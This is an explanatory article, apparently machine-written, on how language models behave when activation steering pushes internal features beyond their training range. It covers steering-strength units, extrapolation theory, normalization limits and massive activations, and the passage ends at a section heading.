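# How language models behave when internal features take magnitudes never seen in training

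## What does it mean for a feature to be outside its training range?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model represents each token by a long list of numbers called an activation. Many concepts, such as a landmark, a mood or a bug in a piece of code, correspond to directions in the space of these lists. The farther an activation extends along one of these directions, the more strongly the concept is present. Text like the training data produces only a limited range of strengths. Researchers can edit activations while a model runs and push a concept far past that range, either to change the model's behavior or to find out what a direction does. Whether the model's behavior stays predictable beyond that range matters to these researchers and to people who monitor activations for signs of trouble.

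### The residual stream and its features

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similarly structured layers. For each token, a vector called the residual stream runs through the stack, and every layer adds its output to this vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the residual stream as the model's main communication channel. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers.

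No layer works on this vector directly. A normalization layer (LayerNorm or RMSNorm) first rescales it to a standard size, so one step through the stack is

h_new = h + F(Norm(h)),

where h is the residual stream and F is the layer's own computation. What F computes therefore depends on the direction of h far more than on its length, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out. Length here is the ordinary geometric kind, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

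A feature is a direction in activation space that tracks a concept or property, and the feature activation is the number measuring how strongly the feature is present at one token. A common tool for finding these directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained to approximate an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its first half computes the feature activations and sets negative values to zero. Its second half multiplies each feature activation by that feature's direction and adds up the results. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, the largest with about 34 million features, on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the original activations, leaving up to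 35% unexplained.

### Adding and clamping

There are two usual ways to push a feature. The simpler one adds a steering vector v to the residual stream, multiplied by a steering strength α:

h becomes h + αv.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) builds a steering vector by running a model on two sets of prompts, such as safe and malicious requests about code, averaging the activations over each set, and subtracting one average from the other. SAE directions can also serve as steering vectors.

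Clamping sets a feature's activation to a fixed value c, whatever the input. If the feature's current activation is a and its direction d has length 1, the activation vector h becomes h + (c − a)d. Templeton's team used this method on Claude 3 Sonnet, most famously with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

Adding a constant to a feature preserves its variation between tokens, while clamping the feature removes it. Suppose a feature ranges from 0 to 8. Adding 10 shifts the range to between 10 and 18, and a token that had more of the feature still has more. Clamping the feature at 10 sets it to 10 on every token, so it no longer carries any information about the input.

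### Three units for one push

Papers report the size of an added vector αv as the raw coefficient α, as a multiple of the feature's largest activation in a sample of text, or as relative strength r. Relative strength is the length of the added vector divided by the length of the activation vector h that receives it, so r = |α|·‖v‖ / ‖h‖.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the units relate. The residual stream at some layer typically has length 100. One feature has a direction of length 1, and its activation never exceeds 8 in a large sample. A researcher clamps the feature to ten times that maximum, so its contribution to the stream has length 80. If the feature was absent before, the raw coefficient is 80, the multiple of the maximum is 10, and r is 80/100, or 0.8.

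Pushing a feature far beyond its natural maximum can substantially change the activation's direction and length. Suppose the rest of the activation is perpendicular to the feature and keeps its length of 100. At its natural maximum of 8, the feature tilts the activation by less than 5 degrees. At 80, the tilt is about 39 degrees and the total length rises to 128. The next normalization layer scales the activation back down, which shrinks everything else in it by 22%.

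Of the three units, the raw coefficient travels worst, because the residual stream does not have one length. Layers write to it only by addition, so it tends to grow. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B. A model could compensate with larger weights in later layers, but most training recipes include weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which discourages this. From the input embeddings to the final layers the growth often amounts to several orders of magnitude, according to *LayerRoPE* (2026). Over shorter stretches it is more modest. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) compared five layers in each of three models and stopped before the last ones, and *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) covered a range of layers in three others:

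| Model | Growth in residual-stream length over the layers measured | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 3.1-fold | *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* |
| Pythia | 3.7-fold | *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* |
| Llama | 8.8-fold | *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* |
| GPT-2 small | 4.3-fold | *Intrinsic Structure* |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.5-fold | *Intrinsic Structure* |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.4-fold | *Intrinsic Structure* |

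If the length grows fourfold over the stretch, a vector with a relative strength of 0.8 at the start has a relative strength of 0.2 at the end. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the length grows by a factor of about 1.33 per layer, so moving the same vector three layers later cuts its relative strength by more than half.

Differences between models are even larger. At matching layers, the residual stream in GPT-J and Pythia is 4.8 to 20.1 times as long as in Llama. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, α = 2 in a Llama model had the same relative strength and qualitative effects as α = 60 in a Qwen model. Storage format may also matter. The study gives typical lengths of about 430 for its Qwen model with weights compressed to four bits and about 50 for 16-bit models, and it attributes the gap to the compression.

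*Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used steering coefficients of 8 to 14 in Llama and 200 to 1,200 in Google's Gemma. Longer residual stream vectors in Gemma would explain this gap better than the paper's main explanation, that the two SAEs scale their feature directions differently. The steering formula divides each direction by its own length before multiplying by the coefficient, which removes any difference in scale.

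Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, show how the choice of unit can contribute to a wrong conclusion. They steered Qwen3 models toward concepts such as Paris. With a fixed raw coefficient, the effect on the probability of the target word grew steadily from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which looks like an ability that emerges with scale. But the same coefficient shifted activations by 0.12 to 0.27 of their length across the models, with no clear relation to size. Once they matched relative strength and chose the layer and strength on separate concepts, no significant trend remained. The unit, the choice of output measure, and the fixed layer and strength all contributed to the trend, and correcting any one of them removed it.

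Relative strength is the better unit for comparing pushes, but its value depends on which activation length is used. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, divides by the average length at the layer, while Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, scale the push to each token's own length. The choice matters most at the first token, where activations are often enormous in normal use. In Llama-3.1-8B, the length at that position peaks at 310 times the usual, according to *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026). Including one such token in the average over a 100-token prompt quadruples the average, so a researcher who aims for a relative strength of r = 0.5 will apply about r = 2 to every ordinary token.

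Perturbations of equal relative strength can affect models differently. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) injected noise in proportion to the length of each model's residual-stream vectors, and the StarCoder and Pythia models were still less robust to it than OpenLLaMA.

### How large is a maximum?

Relative strength also doesn't show whether a value is normal for the particular feature, while the multiple of the maximum does. At a layer where activations have length 100, a push of r = 0.2 takes an absent feature to 20. That is ten times the maximum for a feature that normally peaks at 2, but an ordinary value for one that peaks at 40.

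Nobody knows a feature's true maximum in training, because researchers estimate it from a sample, and the largest value in a sample can only go up as the sample grows. Templeton and colleagues labeled a feature "dead" if it was never active in 10 million tokens, which applied to roughly 65% of the features in their largest SAE. Some of these features may do nothing, but others may respond to things too rare to turn up in 10 million tokens, and their observed maximum is zero. A feature that fires once per million tokens would appear about ten times in such a sample, and the largest of ten values is a poor estimate of the largest in a training set of trillions of tokens. "Ten times the maximum" therefore means ten times the maximum of a given sample, which may be much less than ten times the largest value in training.

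SAE units can also make magnitudes harder to compare. Templeton and colleagues first rescaled the activations so that their average squared length equals the number of entries. In a model with 4,096 entries, a typical activation would then be about 64 long, whatever its original length. A maximum in those units has to be converted back before it can be compared with a raw coefficient.

### What exactly has never occurred?

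An edited activation can be new to a model in several ways. The multiple of the maximum measures only the most obvious one, where a feature exceeds its own maximum, as the feature at 80 does in the example above.

A feature can also take an ordinary value alongside other features in a combination that never occurred in training. An example is setting a bridge feature to 6, well inside its range, while the model is completing a tax form. Steering at moderate strength on unrelated prompts constantly produces such combinations, and common checks miss them. *Rule vs. Consequence*, for instance, tested whether its edit stayed within the usual distribution by looking at each of the vector's coordinates separately. At the strongest setting, 94.2% of them lay within three standard deviations of their usual mean, compared with the 99.7% expected from a bell curve. The edit therefore had some measurable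 effect on single coordinates, but checking them separately cannot detect an unusual combination of normal values.

Finally, the total length may be one that never occurs. How unusual a given length is depends on the model. Where 100 is typical, a length of 128 could be unheard of in one model but ordinary in another. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) sampled seven models from four families and found lengths tightly clustered around a typical value at each layer. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) used ten collections of text and found lengths fairly concentrated in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models, but much more spread out in Gemma.

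An activation can have an ordinary length while one of its features is far outside its training range. For example, shrinking the clamped activation from length 128 to 100 makes its length ordinary but leaves the feature at 62, nearly eight times its maximum in training. Results from Aparin and Gaintseva give a reason to expect an activation's direction to matter more for meaning than its length. Simple classifiers given only the direction recognized truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity about as well as classifiers given the whole activation, while those given only the length did little better than chance.

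### Saturation, linear extrapolation or breakdown

There are three simple hypotheses about what happens as a feature goes past its training range.

- **Saturation:** further increases change behavior less and less. The rescaling in normalization layers is one reason to expect it.
- **Linear extrapolation:** the response keeps growing in proportion to the feature. If later layers respond to a feature roughly as a weighted sum would, nothing special need happen at the edge of the training range.
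- **Breakdown:** the output loses coherence, accuracy or its dependence on the prompt. Training never tested the model's weights on such inputs, and a very large feature leaves little room for everything else in the activation.

A single model could show all of them, each at a different strength or on a different measure. A language model's last step computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities that sum to one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the log-odds of some answer, log(p/(1 − p)) where p is its probability, start at −4 and rise by exactly 1 for each unit of steering. At strengths of 0, 4, 8 and 12, the probability is 2%, 50%, 98% and 99.97%. The same results would look like linear extrapolation on a plot of log-odds and like saturation on a plot of probabilities.

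Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove something similar for a simplified model in which steering moves every logit along a straight line. As steering gets stronger, the probability of most individual tokens rises to a peak and then falls, while the combined probability of all tokens in the target concept follows an S-shaped curve and levels off. In real models, the logits themselves can depart from straight lines. When Wu and colleagues compared the log-probabilities of target and control words, the gap between them widened at first and then narrowed as stronger steering degraded the output.

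Judging steered models by the text they write can lead to yet another conclusion. Raj steered four models at strengths chosen to lower standard benchmark scores by no more than three percentage points. In 48 of 55 cases, the effect on multiple-choice answers held up on new questions. Raj then had the models write free-form responses, which a judge model scored from 0 to 4. Scores for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, moved in the intended direction, averaging 1.35 when steered down, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when steered up. Hallucination scores rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether Raj steered up or down. In 12 of 288 sets of answers, all from Llama 3.1, at least one response never ended, a failure that a multiple-choice test cannot detect.

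## What does the architecture do to a feature that grows without limit?

As a feature grows in a network without normalization layers, the outputs usually end up moving along a straight line. In a transformer, the outputs instead level off at values that depend on the steering vector and no longer on the prompt. Both conclusions draw on research into how neural networks handle inputs far from their training data. That research applies to steering because the layers after an edit form a network whose input is the edited activation. If a researcher edits the residual stream after layer 10 of a 32-layer model, that network is the remaining 22 layers.

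Studies of extrapolation only partly match the case of steering a transformer. Most use small networks that take a single vector, while the later layers of a transformer take one vector per token. Several of the proofs leave out normalization or assume infinitely wide layers. Many also scale an input up from zero, whereas steering starts at an ordinary activation h and adds αv. This difference matters little at extreme strengths, where h is much smaller than αv.

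### Without normalization, outputs follow a straight line

Neural networks get their flexibility from a simple nonlinear step called the activation function. The most studied one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative numbers with zero, so its graph is two straight pieces joined at a bend. A network built from ReLUs divides its input space into a finite number of regions, and inside each region the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. An input that moves along a straight path can leave each region only once, so it eventually enters a region it never leaves, and from then on the output changes at a constant rate.

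This argument doesn't show how far out the last bend lies. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved a sharper result for two-layer ReLU networks trained with squared error. Along any direction from the origin, the slope of the output approaches a constant, coming within ε of it at a distance of order 1/ε. The proof assumes the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, which means infinitely wide layers, a particular scaling of the random starting weights, and training in infinitely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the outputs also became nearly linear almost as soon as the input left the training range. A straight line fitted to the predictions there always explained more than 99% of their variance.

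Linear extrapolation is often wrong. The networks that Xu and colleagues trained failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They extrapolated linear functions well, but only if the training data covered enough directions. Errors were much larger when one input dimension never varied in training or when some dimensions only took values of one sign. So if a feature is only ever absent or present in training, a steady response to more of it doesn't guarantee that the same line continues below zero under negative steering.

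Linear growth in a classifier's logits drives it toward certainty. In the final region, the logit of each class k has the form a_k + b_k·t, where t is the distance traveled. The lead of the class with the largest slope over each of the others therefore grows in proportion to t. If two classes start level and their slopes differ by 0.5, the leader has a probability of 99.3% at a distance of 10 and 99.995% at a distance of 20. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the probability of one class tends to 1 along almost every direction from the origin. The only condition is that no two classes have exactly the same slopes throughout a region, and such a tie is very unlikely in a normally trained network. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, only increases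 the distance needed to reach the same confidence.

A ReLU network's high confidence far from its training data doesn't reflect evidence, because the input's direction determines the class and the confidence comes only from distance. Not every architecture behaves this way. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose outputs are sums of bumps centered on the training examples. Far from all the examples, every bump fades to zero and the classes become equally likely.

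The paper notes that its theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because the theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit and pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Activations in the residual stream are limited only by the computer's number format, so in this respect the theorem suits them better than the images that motivated it.

Language models mostly use smoother activation functions, such as GELU and the closely related SiLU. GELU multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it, so the result is close to x for large positive x and close to zero for large negative x. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) shows that a GELU network usually grows in both directions, because its units can have input weights of either sign. In a network with 64 hidden units trained to compute x² for x between −3 and 3, the 34 units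 with positive input weights produced growth to the right, with a slope of 5.50, and the 30 units with negative input weights produced growth to the left, with a slope of −5.93. At x = 200 and x = −200, the outputs were about 1,100 and 1,180, while the correct answer is 40,000. Of 15 networks with 4 to 128 units, 14 grew in both directions, and the exception had only positive input weights.

A network with sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, leveled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. For steering, the GELU result means that a strong negative push turns some units off while others, with weights of the opposite sign, respond more and more.

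### Some predictions drift toward a constant

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found what looks like the opposite, that predictions moved closer to a constant as inputs became less familiar. They trained image and text models on eight datasets and tested them on less familiar inputs, such as noisy photographs, sketches of the same objects, and product reviews by new users. The constant was often near the best prediction a model could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that prediction is the frequency of each class in the training data. Not all outputs shrank, since models that also predicted their own margin of error gave larger margins for less familiar inputs.

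To find the cause, Kang and colleagues examined the activations of models trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. Rotated digits and noisy photographs lined up less well with the directions that the weight matrices respond to, so their signals weakened in the later layers. The biases, which are constants that each layer adds whatever the input, then dominated the output. When the researchers set a late layer's activations to zero, leaving only the constants, the output was close to the best constant prediction.

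The exceptions fit this explanation. Digits altered to fool a classifier produced larger activations than normal digits, and the predictions moved away from the constant. In models that estimate age from faces, blurring the photographs weakened the activations. Scattering extreme pixels over the photographs strengthened the activations and raised the estimated age, perhaps because the models treated the rough texture as wrinkles.

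Growth along a line and drift toward a constant are compatible because the two groups of studies change different things. In the growth theorems, an input keeps its direction and gets longer. Kang and colleagues mostly change what an input contains, and their proofs cover only inputs up to a fixed length. Suppose an unfamiliar image produces signals a tenth as strong as usual, so that the biases dominate. In a ReLU network without normalization, multiplying every pixel by 1,000 would make those signals about 100 times as strong as usual, and the output would again grow along a line as the input was scaled up.

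Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference to the settings, noting that probabilities can't exceed 1, that normalization layers limit activations, and that the drift appears with high-dimensional inputs. The limit on probabilities can't be the main reason, because the classifiers in Hein's theorem have it too and still approach certainty in one class rather than the class frequencies. The drift doesn't require normalization either, since Kang and colleagues saw similar trends with batch normalization, with layer normalization, and without either. Whether the hidden signals shrink or grow explains more of the evidence, including the exceptions.

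A steering vector for a concept resembles the deliberately altered digits more than the noisy photographs, because researchers choose it to match something the later layers respond to. The concept is therefore unlikely to fade out through weak signals, but normalization can make the prompt fade out.

### Normalization puts a ceiling on the output

A normalization layer discards the magnitude of its input, and a single one can be enough to stop the growth. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) studies infinitely wide networks trained to convergence in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. For these networks, the average prediction over random starting weights is a weighted sum of similarity scores between the new input and each training example. Without normalization, the scores grow with the input's magnitude, and for some training sets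 the average prediction grows without limit. One LayerNorm anywhere in the network keeps the scores below a fixed maximum, which caps the average prediction for any finite training set. The proof also covers smooth activation functions such as GELU.

Networks of ordinary size behaved as the theory predicts. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks with two layers of 128 units on simple curves. Beyond the training data, the network without LayerNorm continued the trend from the edge of the data, while every network with at least one LayerNorm soon leveled off. The position of the LayerNorm made little difference. Leveling off can also improve accuracy. On proteins larger than any in the training set, networks with LayerNorm explained 50% of the variance in a measure of structure, compared with 31% for the network without it. On proteins within the training size range, the results were nearly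 equal, at 59–60% with LayerNorm and 58% without.

This guarantee depends on how training selects the weights. Ziomek and colleagues also prove that no single bound covers every network that contains a LayerNorm and fits its training data as well as possible. A transformer language model has a simpler safeguard, because it normalizes the residual stream one last time just before computing the logits. For RMSNorm, this step is

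LN(h) = √d · (h / ‖h‖) ⊙ γ,

where d is the number of entries in h, γ is a learned list of scaling factors, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. If all the factors are 1, the result always has length √d. The model multiplies this result by its unembedding matrix W, which has one row for each possible token. The logit of a token with row w therefore can't exceed √d · max|γ| · ‖w‖, whatever anyone does to the residual stream. The gaps between logits have a maximum too, so the probability of a token can come close to 1 but can't approach it indefinitely, as it does in Hein's theorem.

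### The limit for a steered transformer

A ceiling doesn't determine where the logits end up. Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out their limit for a standard transformer in which the researcher adds αv to the residual stream of every token at some layer. At the end of the model, the stream is

h + αv + R(α),

where h is the activation before the edit and R(α) is the sum of everything the later layers add.

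The proof depends on R(α) staying below some bound however large α becomes. Each later layer receives a normalized copy of the stream, and this copy's length has a fixed maximum. Attention computes weighted averages of vectors derived from these copies, and the feed-forward part of each layer applies a fixed continuous function to them, so the outputs of both are bounded. R(α) is a sum of a fixed number of these outputs, so it is bounded too.

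The term αv has no such bound. Layers only add to the stream, and these additions, known as skip connections, carry αv unchanged to the end of the model. As α grows, αv dwarfs both h and R(α), and the last normalization layer produces almost the same result as it would for v alone. The logits therefore tend to

LN(v)Wᵀ as α → +∞, and LN(−v)Wᵀ as α → −∞.

Neither formula contains h, so in the limit the model assigns the same probabilities to the next token after every prompt. The same holds for LayerNorm unless the entries of v are all equal, in which case subtracting their average leaves zero. Clamping a feature to ever larger values leads to the same limit, with the feature's direction in place of v.

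The formula also omits the intermediate layers. LN(v)Wᵀ is what the model would compute if it skipped them and converted v straight into logits. At moderate strengths, a steering vector can work through the responses it triggers in later layers. At extreme strengths, those responses still occur but are too small relative to αv to affect the output. A vector that steers well at moderate strength can therefore favor unrelated words at extreme strength if it promotes the intended words only after later layers process it.

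Strong negative steering also approaches a limit, LN(−v). With RMSNorm, this equals −LN(v), so every logit has the opposite sign from its limit under positive steering, and the tokens that were most likely there become the least likely. The tokens that become most likely need not be opposite in meaning to the steered concept. At α = −200, none of the top tokens that Taimeskhanov and colleagues plotted were related to it.

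The α needed to approach the limit depends on the layer. The remaining influence of the prompt and the later layers is roughly the length of h + R(α) divided by the length of αv. Suppose the stream normally grows fourfold after the edit, and the later layers still write about as much under steering. Then αv needs a relative strength of r = 40 at the edit to end up ten times as long as everything else. The same relative strength therefore brings the final stream closer to the limit when the edit is near the end of the model than when it is near the start.

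### Steering only some of the tokens

The theorem requires a nonzero push at every token position in the prompt, but its reasoning applies to each token separately, so it also covers steering only some of them. At a steered token, αv dominates the stream whatever happens at other positions, because their contribution through attention is bounded. A model predicts the next token from the last token's stream, so steering the last token alone makes the next prediction independent of the prompt in the limit. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered only the last token, they saw much the same pattern as when they steered the whole prompt, with a few tokens, many of them related to the concept, coming to dominate.

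An unsteered token has no αv in its own residual stream, so steering affects it only through attention. Attention operates on normalized copies of the steered tokens, which approach LN(v) at every later layer as α grows. Each steered token then acts like a token with fixed content, so its influence on the unsteered token levels off. The prediction at the unsteered token still depends on that token and on any unsteered tokens before it.

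If a researcher steers the whole prompt but not the tokens that the model goes on to write, only the first new token comes from the prompt-independent limit. The model predicts later tokens from unsteered streams, which can draw on the newly written text but on little of the prompt's content. If the researcher steers the new tokens as well, every new token comes from the same probabilities, so a model that always picks the most likely token repeats the same token forever.

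Adding a vector at every position can still barely change the first token's activation, because that activation is often enormous already (the next section explains why). In Llama-3.1-8B, it peaks at 310 times the usual length. At that peak, a vector with r = 10 on ordinary tokens has r = 0.03 on the first token.

### How quickly the prompt fades

Simple geometry shows what normalization does at any finite strength. Suppose v is at right angles to h. By Pythagoras' theorem, adding v at relative strength r increases the length of the stream from ‖h‖ to ‖h‖√(1 + r²). Leaving aside the learned factors γ, RMSNorm then scales the result back to a standard length. The component from the original content has 1/√(1 + r²) times that length, and the component from the added feature has r/√(1 + r²) times that length.

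| Relative strength r | Original content, 1/√(1 + r²) | Added feature, r/√(1 + r²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99995 |

The two shares don't add up to 1 because they belong to perpendicular directions. Their squares do.

When the relative strength r is small, the feature's share grows almost in proportion to r, and the original content loses very little. Past an r of about 2, raising it further adds little of the concept and mostly reduces the prompt's share. Going from 2 to 10 increases the feature's share by only 11% but cuts the share of the original content by 78%. Going from 10 to 100 adds half a percent to the feature's share and cuts the original content's share to a tenth. The same geometry therefore causes both saturation and breakdown, even though they appear in different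 measurements.

The formula gives a signal's strength, not its effect on behavior. At r = 10, the information in the prompt is still present at a tenth of its usual strength. But the later layers were trained on full-strength signals, so a signal this weak may not activate units that normally respond to it. Kang and colleagues found something similar for unfamiliar images, where constants outweighed the weakened signals. In a steered model, αv acts as the constant, so the output settles on what v promotes, whereas the unfamiliar images led to something like the average of the training data.

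Computations that take several steps should weaken most. A later layer adds its result to a stream that is √(1 + r²) times its usual length, so the next normalization layer shrinks that result too. Suppose r = 10 and each layer responds in proportion to its input. The first of two layers receives the prompt's content at a tenth of its usual strength and writes a result a tenth as large, which the second layer then receives at a hundredth of its usual strength. A push that eliminates multi-step reasoning could therefore still leave some of the direct association between a word in the prompt and the next word.

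Real steering vectors are rarely exactly perpendicular to the activation. If c is the cosine of the angle between v and h, the new length is ‖h‖√(1 + 2rc + r²). A vector that points partly against h shortens the stream at first. With c = −0.6 and r = 0.6, the length falls to 80% of the original, and normalization then scales up what remains by a quarter. At large r the angle hardly matters, and the shares approach those in the table.

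### Tests at very large strengths

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 with 8 billion. They measured cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy rose as they moved the steering strength α away from 0 in either direction, then flattened at large strengths.

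The limit implies that cross-entropy levels off as α grows. If a model gives token t the same probability q(t) after every prompt, its cross-entropy is −Σ f(t) log q(t), where f(t) is how often t occurs in the text. This value doesn't depend on α. It is lowest when q equals f, which is the best constant prediction in Kang's sense. In the limit, a steered model therefore can't predict text better than a table of token frequencies, and it does worse to the extent that v favors particular tokens.

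The most likely next tokens at α = 200 also fit the prediction. They included "horrifying", "terror" and "murderous" for steering toward evil, "happiness" and "ecstatic" for joy, and "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for mathematics. The match was looser for vaguer concepts such as lying, where the top tokens included "thieves", "truth" and "spiritual". These examples are whole words selected from the ten most likely tokens, so they illustrate the tendency but don't measure how common it is.

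Steering in early layers produced fewer words related to the concept than steering in middle and late layers. The formula LN(v)Wᵀ may explain this, because it converts v directly into words. A vector from a late layer is already close to a form that the unembedding matrix can convert into related words, while one from an early layer would first need processing by later layers, and that processing no longer affects the output.

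Another comparison supports this explanation. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, which has no intermediate layers, the tokens that dominate at large α are those whose probability rises by the largest factor from ordinary contexts to contexts about the concept. In real models, such tokens generally dominated when the researchers steered the final layer but not when they steered intermediate layers.

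Both the plateau and the concept words are indirect evidence. The strength α is a raw coefficient, so α = 200 can bring one model much closer to the limit than another. A more direct test would be to steer a model on many prompts and check whether its probabilities converge on the ones that LN(v)Wᵀ predicts.

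## Why do models carry enormous activations in normal use?

Even without steering, many language models produce a few activation values on ordinary text that are thousands of times larger than typical ones, and still predict well. The very long first-token vector in Llama-3.1-8B is one example. These values barely depend on the text and act as constants that later layers rely on, mainly to control how much tokens attend to one another.

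### Four values out of 40,000

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) coined the term "massive activations" for these values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They define a massive activation as an entry of the residual stream whose absolute value is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median at that layer. When LLaMA2-7B processes a short sentence, at most four of the roughly 40,000 values in each layer's output qualify.

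| Model | Largest value | Median | Entries affected | Tokens affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 0.2 | 1415 and 2533 | The first token and the first period or newline |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 0.4 | 2100 and 4743 | The first token |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 0.3 | 2070 and 3398 | The first token, punctuation, and words such as "and" and "of" |

In LLaMA2-70B, the largest activations exceed 15,000. Massive activations occupy the same few entries regardless of the input, and they emerge suddenly. In LLaMA2-7B, which has 32 layers, they first appear in the output of layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then fade. In LLaMA2-13B, they start at layer 4.

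The size of these enormous activations depends little on the input text. Across 100 sequences, the largest value in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. In LLaMA2-13B, it averaged −1,278 with a standard deviation of 15. For activations of more ordinary size, the standard deviation is about as large as the average or larger.

Very large activations first drew attention as an obstacle to quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory and time. An eight-bit format has 256 levels. If one scale must cover a vector that contains 2,622, neighboring levels are about 20 apart, and an entry of 0.2 rounds to zero. Earlier research on quantization described "outlier features", which are entries with large values on many tokens. Massive activations differ because they affect very few tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B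 and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of them in entries where massive activations occurred.

### Replacing them with zero or with their average

To find out what massive activations do, Sun, Chen and colleagues changed them at the layer where they first appear, setting them either to zero or to their average over 100 sequences, and let the rest of the model run as usual. They measured accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tasks and perplexity on three collections of text. Perplexity is e raised to the cross-entropy, so a perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

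| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity on WikiText | Perplexity on C4 | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | Infinite | Infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to average | 5.47 | 7.86 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to average | 4.88 | 7.22 | 71.92% |

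Setting a few massive activations to zero destroyed both models' performance, but zeroing the same number of median-size activations did no harm. Fixing the massive activations at their average removes any information they could carry about the input, yet this also did no harm, so they act as biases.

The experiment also separates the size of a value from its novelty. In LLaMA2-7B, a value of 2,557 is at the center of the training range for this entry on this token, and zero is 18 standard deviations below it. In LLaMA2-13B, zero is more than 87 standard deviations from the average. Zero, the value that broke the models, is ordinary for most entries, but later layers had hardly ever received it in this entry on this token. A huge value can therefore be harmless, or even necessary, if it was routine in training.

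### How a feed-forward block produces them

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trace massive activations from their origin to their effects. The process usually starts in the feed-forward part of an early layer, which in Llama-style models computes

F(x) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)).

Here x is the normalized activation of one token, and the three W's are weight matrices. The block computes two sets of numbers from x and multiplies them, so its output can grow with the square of a signal in x.

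In LLaMA2-7B, the SiLU function changes little for the tokens that develop massive activations. Each affected entry k of the output is then approximately

F(x)_k ≈ λ_k (s · x)²,

where s is a direction of length 1 and λ_k is an unusually large constant. Normalization fixes the length of x, apart from the learned scaling factors, so the result depends on how well x lines up with s. Doubling the alignment quadruples the output. For most tokens the alignment is negligible.

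All the affected entries share nearly the same direction s, so they increase sharply together, and the constants λ_k set the ratios between them. The numbers from 2024 are consistent with this. The four largest values in LLaMA2-7B were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. They form two pairs, presumably one per token, and in each pair the larger value is about 1.7 times the smaller.

The first token lines up with s because attention applies the same linear transformation to it in every prompt, and in trained models this transformation turns it toward s. Attention consists of parallel heads, and in each head every token has a query, a key and a value, all vectors computed from its normalized activation. The head compares a token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values. The first token has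 no earlier tokens, so its own value always gets a weight of 1 and is what each head outputs.

In the seven models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested, between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens in the vocabulary developed massive activations when placed first. Periods and newlines can also develop them later in the text because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers, much as a first token does.

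Many models also add a special token at the beginning of every text, which could itself be a cause. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) separated the effect of this token from that of its position by swapping it with the 16th token. The special token still attracted unusual amounts of attention in its new position, and so did the token now in first place, though the strength of the effect varied between models.

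Once massive activations appear, they change little through most of the model because the middle layers add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to these entries. Near the end, one or a few blocks cancel them by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign.

### From a huge value to an attention sink

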